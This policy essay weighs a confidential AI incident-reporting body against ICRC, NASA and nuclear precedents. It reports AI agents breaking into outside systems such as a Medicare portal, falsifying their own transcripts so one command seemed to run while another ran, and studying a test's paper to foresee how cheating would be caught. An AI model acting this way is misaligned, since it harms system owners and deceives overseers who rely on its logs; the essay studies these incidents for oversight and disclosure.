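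The investigators needed all three visits to get this far. On the first, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, METR checked how complete the set was by taking a random sample of the agents' messages and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Most of the messages about the attack had no matching transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

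For the third visit, OpenAI provided almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time METR traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a particular agent.

METR learned only then that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained such false entries. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but METR could not rule out subtler cases.

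An intermediary that asked for logs by email would probably have received something like the first batch and had no way to tell what was missing. An intermediary should instead ask for two records from different systems, such as the agent's transcript and the network's traffic log, and compare them. In the logistics case, the package server's log would show whether the agent had contacted one outside company or twenty.

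### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and agreed with METR on seven questions. Six closely matched questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. Under the agreement, METR could study the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but not the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the planned fixes. An intermediary would most need to cover these excluded subjects, since another lab would want to know which safeguard failed. OpenAI dealt with safeguards in its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

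METR also couldn't run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. That could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, METR had nearly complete transcripts and interviews with nine researchers, but it did not run the models or search the training data.

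Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them and pick out the important parts. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. An intermediary could avoid this conflict of interest by using another lab's model, but that would give one lab's transcripts to a competitor. It would probably have to run an open model on its own computers, even if that model was less capable.

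METR acknowledges that its investigators worried a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. An intermediary that depends on voluntary reports would face the same pressure in every case, and readers would find the effects harder to see because it would not publish reports on named labs.

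The investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. That expense would not be justified for a minor incident such as one failed password, so the intermediary should reserve site visits for serious incidents and for near misses that recur after a lab says it has fixed them.

Closer access may also reduce what investigators can publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from a document Anthropic gave them. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. In October the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that outsiders can examine evidence that is too commercially sensitive, or too useful to malicious actors, for the company to publish.

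METR then assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers when a finding depended on something Anthropic had removed. The two reviews covered different subjects, so the comparison is loose, but a lab that shows reviewers more will have more to protect when they write up what they saw. An intermediary should have the same right as METR to say that important evidence is missing.

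### Comparing reports

Two reports may describe the same event. If the logistics company noticed the login attempt and reported it, its logs could show whether the agent tried more passwords than the lab thought. Wei and Heim give an example from aviation, where the FAA collects reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in its database and added details to another 7% that others had submitted.

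An outsider with access to several labs can also notice when two reports describe the same failure at different labs. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, drew on confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Irregular linked the Gemini break-ins to similar incidents at other labs, and says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it will share advice on setting up tests.

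Analysts can fail to notice that two labs had the same problem if one reports a "misconfigured proxy" and the other an "agent escape". The form should therefore ask every lab the same few questions, including which component the agent went through and which control should have stopped it. Analysts can also mistake different problems for the same one. Two labs' package servers might both forward requests to the internet, one because of a faulty setting and the other because an agent stole an administrator's password. Advice about the setting would leave the second lab exposed.

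### Six possible authors

Details in a published lesson can reveal which lab sent a report. Suppose six labs, the number in the Frontier Model Forum, could have sent the logistics report. If the intermediary publishes only that an agent reached the internet through a package server, any of the six could be the source. If the lesson adds that the agent was taking part in a simulated break-in at a company, and only three of the labs run that type of test, three candidates remain. If it also mentions that an engineer stopped the agent within minutes, and only one of those three has engineers watching such tests live, readers can identify the lab.

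Each detail seemed harmless when the analyst included it. Removing the lab's name, or even destroying every record of it, would have made no difference.

Rival labs can narrow the list of possible labs faster than the public can. A lab knows it did not write the report, so it starts with five candidates. If it is one of the three that run simulated break-ins, only two candidates remain after the second detail. Its engineers may also recognise the test. For example, Irregular has publicly described an evaluation in which a model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. Anyone who had worked with it would probably recognise it from half that description.

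One remedy is to publish a lesson only after three different labs have reported the same failure. Suppose that each of the six reports it at random, once a year on average. Together they send six reports a year, so the first takes an average of one-sixth of a year to arrive. The second has to come from one of the other five, which takes another fifth of a year, and the third from one of the remaining four, which takes a quarter. The expected wait is therefore

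1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 = 37/60 of a year,

or about seven months. For more than five of those months, the intermediary already has the first report.

The wait grows quickly if fewer labs have the problem:

| Labs that have the failure and report it | Average wait for reports from three labs | Part of the wait after the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 months | 1.3 months |
| 6 | 7.4 months | 5.4 months |
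| 5 | 9.4 months | 7 months |
| 4 | 13 months | 10 months |
| 3 | 22 months | 18 months |
| 2 | Never ends | Never ends |

These figures are optimistic, because some labs will not notice the failure and others will not report it. The rule works worst for a new kind of failure that has appeared at only one lab, which may be the kind other labs most need to hear about.

Aviation hardly has this problem. If one in every thousand ASRS reports described a particular fault, three such reports would arrive in about nine days, and thousands of pilots could have written each one. An AI intermediary could shorten the wait by admitting more members, but adding small developers would do little to hide the source of a report that obviously involves a frontier model.

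The three-lab rule makes sense for the full account of an incident but is much too slow for a warning. The intermediary should send the package-server check to labs within days and withhold everything about the test. Even a bare warning could reveal that someone had just had trouble, and a lab that knew a rival had suspended a test might guess who. The intermediary could hide this for less urgent checks by sending them in a monthly list, mixed with others that its staff had devised or taken from published research, but urgent checks could not wait for the list and would still carry the risk.

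But a warning that leaves out the story of the incident may not persuade anyone. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, argues more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. A lab's managers might reasonably refuse to delay a project if an intermediary told them, without evidence, that a type of test was unsafe. A check that labs can run themselves avoids much of this problem, because an engineer who sees the server forward a request needs no further evidence. Lessons about judgement, such as how long a team ignored an alert, are harder to turn into a check and would become even less persuasive without the story.

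### Lessons that would help an attacker

Some lessons are dangerous to publish even if nobody can tell who supplied them. A human intruder could follow a precise account of how an agent got through the package server, and other agents may use it too. In the Hugging Face case, the agents read the published paper on the test they were taking and tried to work out how the scorer would detect cheating. They were partly wrong, because they expected a check that OpenAI had not switched on. But the episode suggests that a public description of how a monitoring system failed could help a later agent get past one.

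Security researchers usually deal with this problem by telling a product's maker about a flaw first and publishing after a fixed period, often 90 days. The intermediary could release the logistics lesson in stages:

1. The server's maker gets the technical details at once, so that it can prepare a fix.
2. Labs and outside evaluators that use the server get the check and a temporary remedy, such as blocking all outside addresses.
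3. Other members get a general description once most users have installed the fix.
4. The public gets the lesson, without the steps an attacker would need, after the risk of identifying the lab has also fallen.

The second stage requires the most trust because each recipient learns of a weakness that its competitors may not yet have fixed. The intermediary could restrict how recipients use the information, as the Frontier Model Forum does, but it would struggle to prove that a recipient had broken the restrictions. Governments are a particular worry because an intelligence service could exploit the weakness before the labs fixed it. The intermediary should therefore send early details only to organisations that run the affected software. A health ministry that ran it would qualify, but a government would not receive the details merely because it was a member.

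Staged release can also leave out a small developer that uses the same package server but has never joined, and it may hear nothing until the third or fourth stage. The server's maker can reach such customers by issuing a fix to everyone, but attackers often study a fix to find the flaw. The intermediary should set a final publication date in advance so that one slow company can't keep everyone else waiting. It could extend the date if publication would put people in immediate danger, and should record why.

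### What to keep, and who might steal it

Once the lab confirms its fix, the intermediary has to decide what to delete. NASA returns the pilot's name and keeps a de-identified report, but that would not be enough here, because the technical details could reveal which of the six labs sent it. Deleting everything would be safer for the lab but would prevent later comparisons. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident. If another lab had reported a similar one in January and the intermediary had deleted the file after six months, nobody could have matched the two.

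The intermediary can keep enough for matching without keeping the whole report. Staff could replace each internet address in a report with a hash, a code calculated from the address, and then compare the hashes. An ordinary hash gives weak protection. IPv4, the older and still common type of address, has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so a thief could calculate the hash of every one and look up the original. The calculation should therefore also use a secret key, which the intermediary keeps on a separate machine.

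Encryption alone is not enough, as a breach at the ICRC shows. In January 2022 the ICRC announced that intruders had reached personal data on more than 515,000 people, including detainees, missing people and families separated by war. The data came from a programme that reunites families and was stored on servers at an outside company in Switzerland. The intruders got in on 9 November 2021 through a known flaw that the ICRC had not patched, and went unnoticed for 70 days. The data was encrypted, but the intruders could read it by posing as legitimate users. They had written some of their code specifically for the ICRC's servers, so the attack was targeted.

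An AI intermediary would hold far fewer records, but a single one could describe how to break into a lab's systems. Attackers already target organisations that do similar work. METR (2026) disclosed that in March somebody stole one of its access keys for public AI models and used a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, and it treats both episodes as near misses.

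Hackers used the stolen key to run up a bill of $600,000, and weeks passed before anyone noticed, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems, so that a mistake in one no longer exposes the other. It has also hired a head of security. An intermediary would need both safeguards before it accepted its first report, so it would have to spend a good deal of money before it had anything to show its funders.

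Law can give the intermediary's data some protection. In June 2022 the ICRC signed an agreement with Luxembourg that covers its data, its equipment and any data centre it uses there, including space it rents from a commercial provider. The agreement makes these inviolable, as Raab-Gray and Marelli (2025) explain in *Inviolability in the digital era*. Unlike immunity, which matters only when somebody starts legal proceedings, inviolability applies at all times and obliges the host state to protect the data as well as to leave it alone. But the agreement binds only Luxembourg, so another country's spies could ignore it.

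The intermediary can best protect against theft by keeping little worth stealing. It should delete the lab's name and the details of the attack once the lab has confirmed the fix and the staff have no more questions. It could keep the coded addresses and the answers to the standard questions for perhaps two years, on a machine with no network connection. The lab would keep its own dated receipt, because after the deletion the intermediary could no longer confirm who had sent the report.

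## What confidentiality costs in accountability

An intermediary that keeps a lab's secrets also withholds them from people with a good reason to know, such as the owner of a system that an AI agent entered. The ICRC has faced this problem for longer than any comparable body, and it regards one case in which it stayed silent as the worst failure in its history.

### The appeal the ICRC never issued

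In *Dialogue with the past*, a 2002 address, Bugnion, then the ICRC's director for international law, recounts that senior ICRC officials knew of the genocide of Europe's Jews by the summer of 1942. The ICRC had drafted a public appeal about the bombing of civilians, the tightening of the blockade, the deportation and massacre of civilians, and prisoners whom the existing Geneva Convention did not protect. On 14 October 1942 the Committee, the ICRC's governing body, decided not to issue the appeal.

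Even the members of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who most wanted an appeal thought it would change nothing. The Committee also feared that an appeal would endanger its work with prisoners of war, which Germany still allowed. Less creditably, it feared embarrassing Switzerland. Philip Etter, who was a member of both the Committee and the Swiss government, helped turn the decision against the appeal.

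The ICRC reasonably feared losing access to prisoners of war if it spoke out. But it had almost no access to the Jews in the camps, so its silence protected the prisoners of war and not the Jews whom Germany was murdering. An AI intermediary could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale if it kept quiet about one lab's dangerous system so that other labs would keep reporting near misses.

The ICRC chose to raise the persecution privately but left this mainly to its local delegations, and its leaders were not closely involved until the summer and autumn of 1944. The historian Jean-Claude Favez, whom Bugnion quotes, asked why nobody had sent a protest letter to Hitler or gone to Berlin. Bugnion considers the ICRC's timidity in private a graver fault than the lack of a public appeal. Confidential dialogue is defensible only if the intermediary uses it to apply real pressure, and outsiders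 cannot see whether it does.

JTA's *Red Cross official apologizes for group's stance in Holocaust* (1997) reports that the ICRC's archives director, George Willemin, called the organization's silence about the Holocaust "the heart of the moral failure". The ICRC has described its response to the genocide as "the greatest failure in the history of the ICRC". It gave Favez unrestricted access to its archives for an independent investigation, but his book did not appear until 1988. A similar investigation of an AI intermediary would have to come within a few years to be of much use.

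### What private warnings did at Abu Ghraib

After the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, ICRC delegates visited the prisons that the occupying forces ran. In July they gave the military about 50 allegations of mistreatment by military intelligence in its section of Camp Cropper, near Baghdad airport. The military closed the section soon afterwards. The delegates then found that mistreatment of the detainees who had been held there fell sharply and even stopped.

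The warnings about Abu Ghraib prison achieved much less. In October, delegates found that guards there were keeping detainees naked in dark, empty cells. They broke off the visit and demanded an explanation, and an intelligence officer told them this was "part of the process". The ICRC sent its findings in November and received an answer in late December. American soldiers took most of the notorious photographs of abuse at the prison during those months. The army opened a criminal investigation only in January 2004, after a soldier, Joseph Darby, gave investigators copies of the photographs.

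The ICRC summarised all this in a confidential report in February 2004. American television broadcast the photographs in April, and the *Wall Street Journal* published the leaked report in May. The leak came too late to stop the abuse, but it showed that commanders had received detailed warnings for months. Without the leak, the public would have found it much harder to ask who had known.

The two prisons suggest that private warnings work better when the people in charge do not want the mistreatment to continue. The officer's answer at Abu Ghraib implied that the mistreatment was deliberate. The ICRC's 2005 guidelines accordingly list a deliberate policy of violations among the grounds for considering public condemnation. An AI intermediary would likewise have to distinguish a lab that had overlooked a weak control from one whose managers had knowingly accepted it.

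### The case for speaking out

During the Biafran war in Nigeria in the late 1960s, several French doctors working for the Red Cross came to think the ICRC was repeating its wartime mistake. Although they had promised to be discreet, one of them, Bernard Kouchner, returned to France and publicly denounced the starvation of Biafra's civilians. In 1971 Kouchner and others founded Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). They argued that witnesses who cannot stop an atrocity should tell people who might be able to, and that an aid organisation's silence can make a terrible situation look acceptable.

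Speaking out can also go wrong. Biafra's leaders used the famine to win foreign support, and the genocide that many of the doctors predicted did not happen after Biafra surrendered in 1970. MSF's first charter barred members from commenting on what they saw, and MSF adopted public testimony only later. In 1985 Ethiopia expelled MSF's French section for condemning the forced resettlement of famine victims, so the section's doctors could no longer treat them.

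Both organisations can work in the same country at war, and the ICRC's silence does less damage if others remain free to talk. An AI intermediary should therefore never ask victims, journalists or outside evaluators to keep quiet about what they have learned elsewhere.

### Victims and courts

The Medicare portal had a flaw that let an outsider run instructions on its server without a private account or password. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, but Services Australia did not confirm the flaw until 15 September, according to Information Age. Anyone else who found the flaw in the meantime might have used it, and a confidential report to an intermediary would not have closed it.

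Victims also need to know about an incident before they can seek compensation. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a note by the law firm Sparke Helmore, explains that people notified of a data breach can use the notice to consider a claim, and can then seek more evidence through discovery or a subpoena. Similarly, a privilege may leave a lab's original logs available, but regulators cannot request logs they do not know exist. GovAI wants independent investigations of serious incidents, which nobody can order without knowing that an incident occurred.

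Defenders of the channel can reply that without it, labs would usually tell nobody. In those cases, a confidential report leaves the victim and the court no worse off, and the intermediary may persuade the lab to warn the victim.

This reply works for the reports that the channel adds, but not for those it diverts from public disclosure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labs have 100 incidents in a year and disclose 30 of them publicly. A new confidential channel then receives 60 reports, including 10 that the labs would otherwise have made public. Other labs can now learn from 80 incidents instead of 30, but the public hears about only 20. That exchange is worthwhile if the ten diverted reports concern near misses, but not if they concern break-ins whose victims never find out.

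### Using a report as an alibi

A lab could use its confidential reports to deflect criticism. Bot Mutiny reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, in September and, according to Marles, did not mention the breach. If OpenAI had reported the breach through a confidential channel, Altman could later have said truthfully that the company had already told the proper body, even though this would have been of no use to the government.

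Guantanamo prosecutors used the ICRC's regular visits as an argument against letting defence lawyers inspect the prison, although the lawyers could not see the ICRC's findings.

An intermediary can forbid members to mention their reports in public. Members could still show a dated receipt to a regulator or court, but the receipt should prove only when the report arrived. It should not imply that the intermediary checked the report or thought the lab's response adequate.

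### *Critical Mass* and the public's right to know

Confidentiality and accountability conflicted in a lawsuit over event reports that INPO, the American nuclear operators' body, gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in confidence. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested copies under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts confidential commercial information. The courts took eight years to decide whether the reports were confidential.

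Under a test from 1974, commercial information was confidential if releasing it would either make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future or cause the provider substantial competitive harm. The NRC had conceded that it could legally compel the plants' owners to hand over the material, so the dispute was about whether people would be less frank under compulsion. In 1991 three appeal judges asked for testimony from ordinary plant workers about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO.

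The full D.C. Circuit set that decision aside in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), so it never received the evidence. It held, by seven votes to four, that information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The majority called it "a matter of common sense" that disclosure would discourage cooperation. They may well have been right, but the case would be stronger evidence for confidentiality if the workers had testified.

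Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later joined the Supreme Court, argued in dissent that people wanted the reports in order to judge how well the NRC was doing its job, which is the main purpose of the Freedom of Information Act. Under the new test, an agency could accept a company's view that something was confidential, and no judge would check whether secrecy served any purpose. She cited a 1990 case in which a court had rejected the government's attempt to withhold animal tests and complaint surveys about silicone breast implants. The new test would make it easier to withhold such material, which a manufacturer had supplied voluntarily and which reflected badly on its product.

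The campaigners also alleged that the NRC had planned much broader compulsory reporting but dropped the plan when INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The majority did not decide whether this was true. They answered that the Freedom of Information Act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that would make the most information public.

If the allegation was true, confidential reporting had taken the place of a rule. But American nuclear plants must also report specified events to the NRC, which publishes those reports. The public sees basic facts about many events, while INPO circulates more candid analysis among its members. AI has no equivalent system of public reports, so a confidential channel would leave outsiders with much less information.

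### Pressure for binding rules

Publicity prompted a quick political response in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before lawmakers on 6 October, less than two weeks after the Prime Minister disclosed the breach (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026). On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. They include options for a "failure to prevent" offence (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) describes further measures that followed the breach.

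It is hard to imagine this happening if only a confidential body had known about the breach. The results are still uncertain, however. The recommendations call for officials to consider compulsory reporting but set no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Legislation is not due until 2027.

An intermediary could also create pressure for rules by publishing patterns in the incidents reported to it. METR's report on 44 incidents at four labs drew on confidential information and still gave legislators something to cite. Published patterns may even lead to better rules than a scandal does, because they show lawmakers which failures are common. But lawmakers have many other demands on their time, and they can ignore an anonymous pattern much more easily than a named company that broke into a Medicare portal.

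### When the intermediary knew

Suppose a lab reports that its agents can get past a certain control, and reports the same failure again three months later. The intermediary responds to each report with a letter. An agent then uses the weakness to shut down a hospital's booking system, and patients miss urgent treatment. Their families would blame the lab, but they would also ask why the intermediary knew about the weakness and only wrote letters.

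The intermediary could answer that it would have known nothing without the promise of confidentiality, and that its ignorance would not have helped the patients. That answer is fair only if the intermediary made good use of what it knew. Bugnion's criticism of the ICRC would apply to an intermediary that kept quiet in public and pressed no harder in private.

The intermediary should therefore record every recommendation it makes and every reply it receives, and keep each file until the weakness it describes is fixed. An outside reviewer with full access could examine these records every two years and publish a judgement on the intermediary's conduct, though labs would then have to trust one more party with their reports. The reviewer would also have to check for conflicts of interest, since the intermediary might go easy on a lab that funds it or lends it staff, much as the Committee worried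 in 1942 about embarrassing Switzerland. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, recommend strong standards for documenting such conflicts in AI incident reporting.

### Safeguards, and what they do to candour

A lab that is legally required to report an incident should have to do so even if it has told the intermediary. For example, if California accepted a federal substitute for its own reporting rules, the substitute would have to include a report to a public authority. This keeps confidential reporting from replacing the legal requirement, but the lab's lawyers would compare the two reports and remove anything from the confidential one that made the official one look incomplete. If a lab had decided that the law did not cover an incident, it might also avoid calling the incident serious in its confidential report.

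Regulators and courts should remain free to use facts they obtain elsewhere. Australia's Cyber Security Act (Australian Government, 2024) offers a partial model. It created a Cyber Incident Review Board, which can make public findings. The Act limits the use of what companies tell the Board as evidence against them, and it prohibits people from disclosing draft reports. However, engineers who know that a court can still obtain their messages may put less in writing, including to one another. A duty to preserve records can stop a lab from deleting messages, but it can't prevent engineers from writing fewer of them.

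Warning the people at risk discourages reporting more than any other safeguard, because a victim can sue or call a journalist. In the earlier model of a lab's choice, an open report cost the lab 40, discovery after silence cost it 100, and a confidential report cost 2 to prepare. If a confidential report leads to a warning that names the lab, its total cost rises to about 42, so silence is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above 42%. If that chance is 20%, reporting becomes cheaper only when the fine for concealment is more than 110. A fine of 110 would raise the cost of discovery to 210, and 20% of 210 is 42.

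Few existing fines are that large compared with what a lab stands to lose. Legislation should therefore impose the duty to warn victims on every lab, whether or not it uses the channel. Labs that obey the law would then lose nothing extra by also reporting to the intermediary. Only better detection would change the behavior of labs willing to break the law, since they would stay silent either way.

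Secrecy could also have a time limit. The ICRC waits at least 40 years to open its files, but accounts of serious AI incidents might become public after five. The lab would have to keep the account and publish it, since the intermediary would delete the lab's name after confirming a fix. The account's authors would write with future readers in mind. Many lawsuits have a time limit shorter than five years, but in some places the limit starts only when victims learn of the harm, so publication could allow a claim that the lab thought had expired. The prospect of publication would probably make labs too guarded about near misses, so the rule should apply only to incidents that harmed someone.

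Publishing totals would do less damage. Each year the intermediary could publish how many reports it received, how many involved outside victims, how long labs took to warn those victims and how many weaknesses remained open. With only six members, even these figures could expose one of them. If the intermediary disclosed that one lab had taken 60 days to warn a victim, journalists would ask all six, and five would deny it, which would identify the sixth. The totals would also mean little until labs counted in the same way, since one might record a hundred failed logins as a single near miss and another as a hundred. Matias and Zhang argue more generally that transparency efforts will be unreliable until standards for AI incidents exist.

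The intermediary should also announce in advance when it will break confidentiality. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the former United Nations official Gabriel Accascina proposes instead to publish lessons from incidents by default and make any exceptions narrow, documented, reviewable and limited in time. Under his proposal, the company whose system failed could correct errors but could not decide alone whether publication was safe.

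An intermediary for AI incidents might promise to contact a victim if the lab had not done so within seven days, and to warn the public if a weakness still endangered other people after 90 days. Such deadlines would tempt a lab to delay its first report or describe a partial remedy as a fix. The intermediary could reduce this temptation by disclosing only what people need to protect themselves and leaving out the lab's own analysis of what went wrong.

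### The Medicare breach with a channel

Suppose a channel had existed when OpenAI logged the breach on 12 August, and OpenAI had reported within four business days, the shortest deadline in the SAFE draft. A channel with safeguards would also have made OpenAI warn Services Australia within three more days. The dates below assume that the Australian government would then have acted at the same speed as it actually did.

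| Step | What happened | Confidential channel alone | Channel with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI logs the breach | By 12 August | By 12 August | By 12 August |
| The intermediary hears | No such body | 18 August | 18 August |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | 10 September | 10 September, later or never | 21 August |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw | 15 September | 15 September, later or never | 26 August |
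| The Prime Minister's office hears | 19 September | 19 September, later or never | 30 August |
| The public hears | 23 September | 23 September, later or never | 3 September |

The duty to warn would have saved 20 days, and the other safeguards would have saved none. No version of the channel could have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed. A confidential channel alone might have made things worse, because OpenAI could have felt less urgency about contacting the agency once it had reported to someone else.

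The intermediary might also have helped by keeping a named security contact at each agency, so that the warning did not sit in a public tip-off inbox for almost 36 hours. It could have told the government that other organisations had suffered similar break-ins, too. The government's own review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found that officials did not consider the incident's wider implications early because they were unsure how novel it was.

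The warning would also have needed to cover more than one portal. OpenAI eventually named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). In August, an analyst at the intermediary could have asked for a list of every outside system the agents had reached or tried to reach.

The date in the table's last row depends on Services Australia being free to talk about the breach. If it had promised secrecy in exchange for the warning, the government could not have disclosed the breach on its own terms, and parliament might not have questioned anyone. The intermediary should therefore never require victims to stay silent in exchange for a warning.

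Other labs would have gained little from a confidential report in this case, because they already knew from the Hugging Face attack that agents could break into real systems. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching billions of training and evaluation runs after that attack. A reader claimed in a comment on Accascina's essay that Anthropic, too, began looking through its logs only after OpenAI went public. A confidential warning might have prompted the same searches, but labs would have been under less pressure to do them or admit what they found.

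### Which incidents should stay confidential

The case for secrecy is strongest when nobody outside the lab needs to act and weakest when someone has already been hurt.

| Incident | Who needs to know | What can stay confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss that touched no outsider | The intermediary, and other labs in de-identified form | The lab's identity and its full account |
| Agent that defeated controls inside the lab | The same, plus any authority the law specifies | The lab's account and analysis |
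| Break-in at another organisation | The owner of the system, at once and with the lab's name | The lab's analysis of its safeguards |
| Continuing danger to people nobody can contact individually | The public | The lab's analysis, and details that would help an attacker |
| Death, serious injury or major disruption | The authorities, those harmed and the public | Details that would help an attacker, and possibly the lab's analysis |
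| Deliberate concealment, or repeated refusal to fix a dangerous weakness | The regulator and anyone still at risk | The identities of staff who reported it |

Labs would often disagree with outsiders about how to classify an incident. The lab considered the failed password at the logistics company a near miss, but the company might call it an attempted break-in. The intermediary could settle most of these cases by asking whether the outsider would do anything differently after hearing about the incident. The company would probably check its logs, so the lab should tell it. The same test would have put the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on the list of organisations to warn in August, even though OpenAI judged its agents' failed attempt there too minor to disclose.

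## What makes such a body trusted, and who could be it

Labs and governments would report only if they trusted the intermediary to keep its promises. Past reporting channels show fairly clearly what earns that trust. No existing organisation has everything required, and the ICRC, whose methods come closest, would probably refuse the job. The best candidate is a new foundation, which could start with a small trial, without a treaty.

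### Why NASA

The FAA's 1975 programme, which ASRS replaced, received no reports in its first six months, according to Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018. (Other accounts say it received a few.) Connell gives this history in *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA. The main airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports, and proposed NASA.

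Connell adds that the legislation helped build trust by naming NASA as the recipient instead of saying only "third party". An unnamed third party might have been a contractor that wanted more work from the FAA, and the FAA could have replaced it later without anyone's approval.

NASA's Ames research centre already studied human error. The FAA's *ASRS*, a paper NASA wrote in about 2002, acknowledges that NASA wanted the reports for its own research. A receiver can therefore have an interest of its own, as long as candid reports serve that interest. A national AI institute that wanted incident data to improve its tests would be in a similar position to NASA, but a security company that might sell its services to the victims would not.

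Pilots trust the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), though it is less independent than it looks. The FAA pays for it, and in 2018 its 28 staff worked for a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. NASA mainly takes responsibility for the promise of confidentiality. A public body could do the same for an AI incident reporting channel and hire others to do most of the work.

### Which features matter most

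| Feature | Case that supports or tests it | How much it matters |
|---|---|---|
| A mandate its users accepted | Pilots rejected the FAA as receiver and accepted NASA | Necessary |
| No power to punish, and no duty to inform those who have it | OpenAI and Anthropic gave the EU's AI Office documents and then received formal demands for more | Necessary, apart from exceptions announced beforehand |
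| No commercial stake | Irregular warned several labs of a fault that was partly its own | Necessary for rival states, but labs have accepted less |
| Money no single party can withdraw | ASRS has lasted fifty years on the FAA's money | Helpful |
| Staff who must keep secrets after they leave | A former ICRC employee was willing to testify about what he had learned at work | Necessary |
| Disclosure rules published in advance | Boston College's interviewees did not know that the law limited its promise | Necessary |
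| Useful lessons returned to reporters | Some railway companies left a confidential system that they thought was ineffective | Necessary after the first year or two |
| A record of kept promises | ASRS has never revealed a reporter's identity | Helpful, but no new body has one |

Exceptions to confidentiality need not destroy trust if they are announced in advance. Pilots still use ASRS even though it passes on reports of crimes and accidents. But an intermediary for AI incidents could not add a new exception after receiving an alarming report.

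Power companies share failures with INPO, and AI labs share them with the Frontier Model Forum, even though competitors help to control both bodies. A Chinese ministry is much less likely to accept a body that American companies own, so commercial independence matters more as membership widens.

Secure funding matters less than it first appears, but a funder can weaken a channel without closing it. Connell said in 2018 that ASRS had received no budget increase since 1997. The number of reports it received each year roughly doubled over the last ten of those years. A body that depends on one funder may survive but have less and less time for each report.

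Feedback, as well as immunity, probably explains some of people's loyalty to ASRS. About 42% of ASRS reports don't involve rule-breaking, Connell told AOPA, so the people who file them have no penalty to avoid. In one case, pilots reported that mirrors at an FAA-approved solar power plant in the California desert were dazzling them. ASRS sent out an alert, which also reached the state's energy commission, and the plant eventually repositioned its mirrors, so the pilots could see that someone had read their reports.

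A new intermediary has no record of its own, but an organization with an established one can run it, as NASA runs ASRS. The intermediary can also let its users oversee it. A committee of pilots' unions, airlines and other aviation groups helped design ASRS, and its members then recommended the system to the people they represented. NASA discusses policy changes with the committee before making them.

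### Where the features conflict

Most people who can understand how an agent escaped from a test work for a lab, used to work for one, or hope to, and many own shares in one. An engineer who returns to a lab after a year at the intermediary could gain a lot from having read a rival's incident reports. ASRS has an easier time hiring because it can use people with long careers in aviation behind them, such as retired captains, who gain nothing by learning that another airline's crew misread a chart. It has also used student pilots from a nearby university for some of the first screening.

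The intermediary could require its staff to sell their shares in AI labs and to wait a year after leaving before joining one. Both rules would shrink an already small pool of applicants, since the labs pay far more than a charity can. It could also keep analysts away from reports by their former employers. But analysts are not supposed to know whose report they are reading, so the few staff who do know would have to assign every case. An analyst who noticed which cases never arrived could learn something about who had sent them.

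INPO deals with the problem by openly using plant owners' employees to inspect one another's plants. That works among companies that rarely compete for the same customers. An AI intermediary would be safer hiring permanent staff from universities and nonprofit evaluators, and asking lab engineers only narrow questions, such as whether a certain setting lets a server forward requests.

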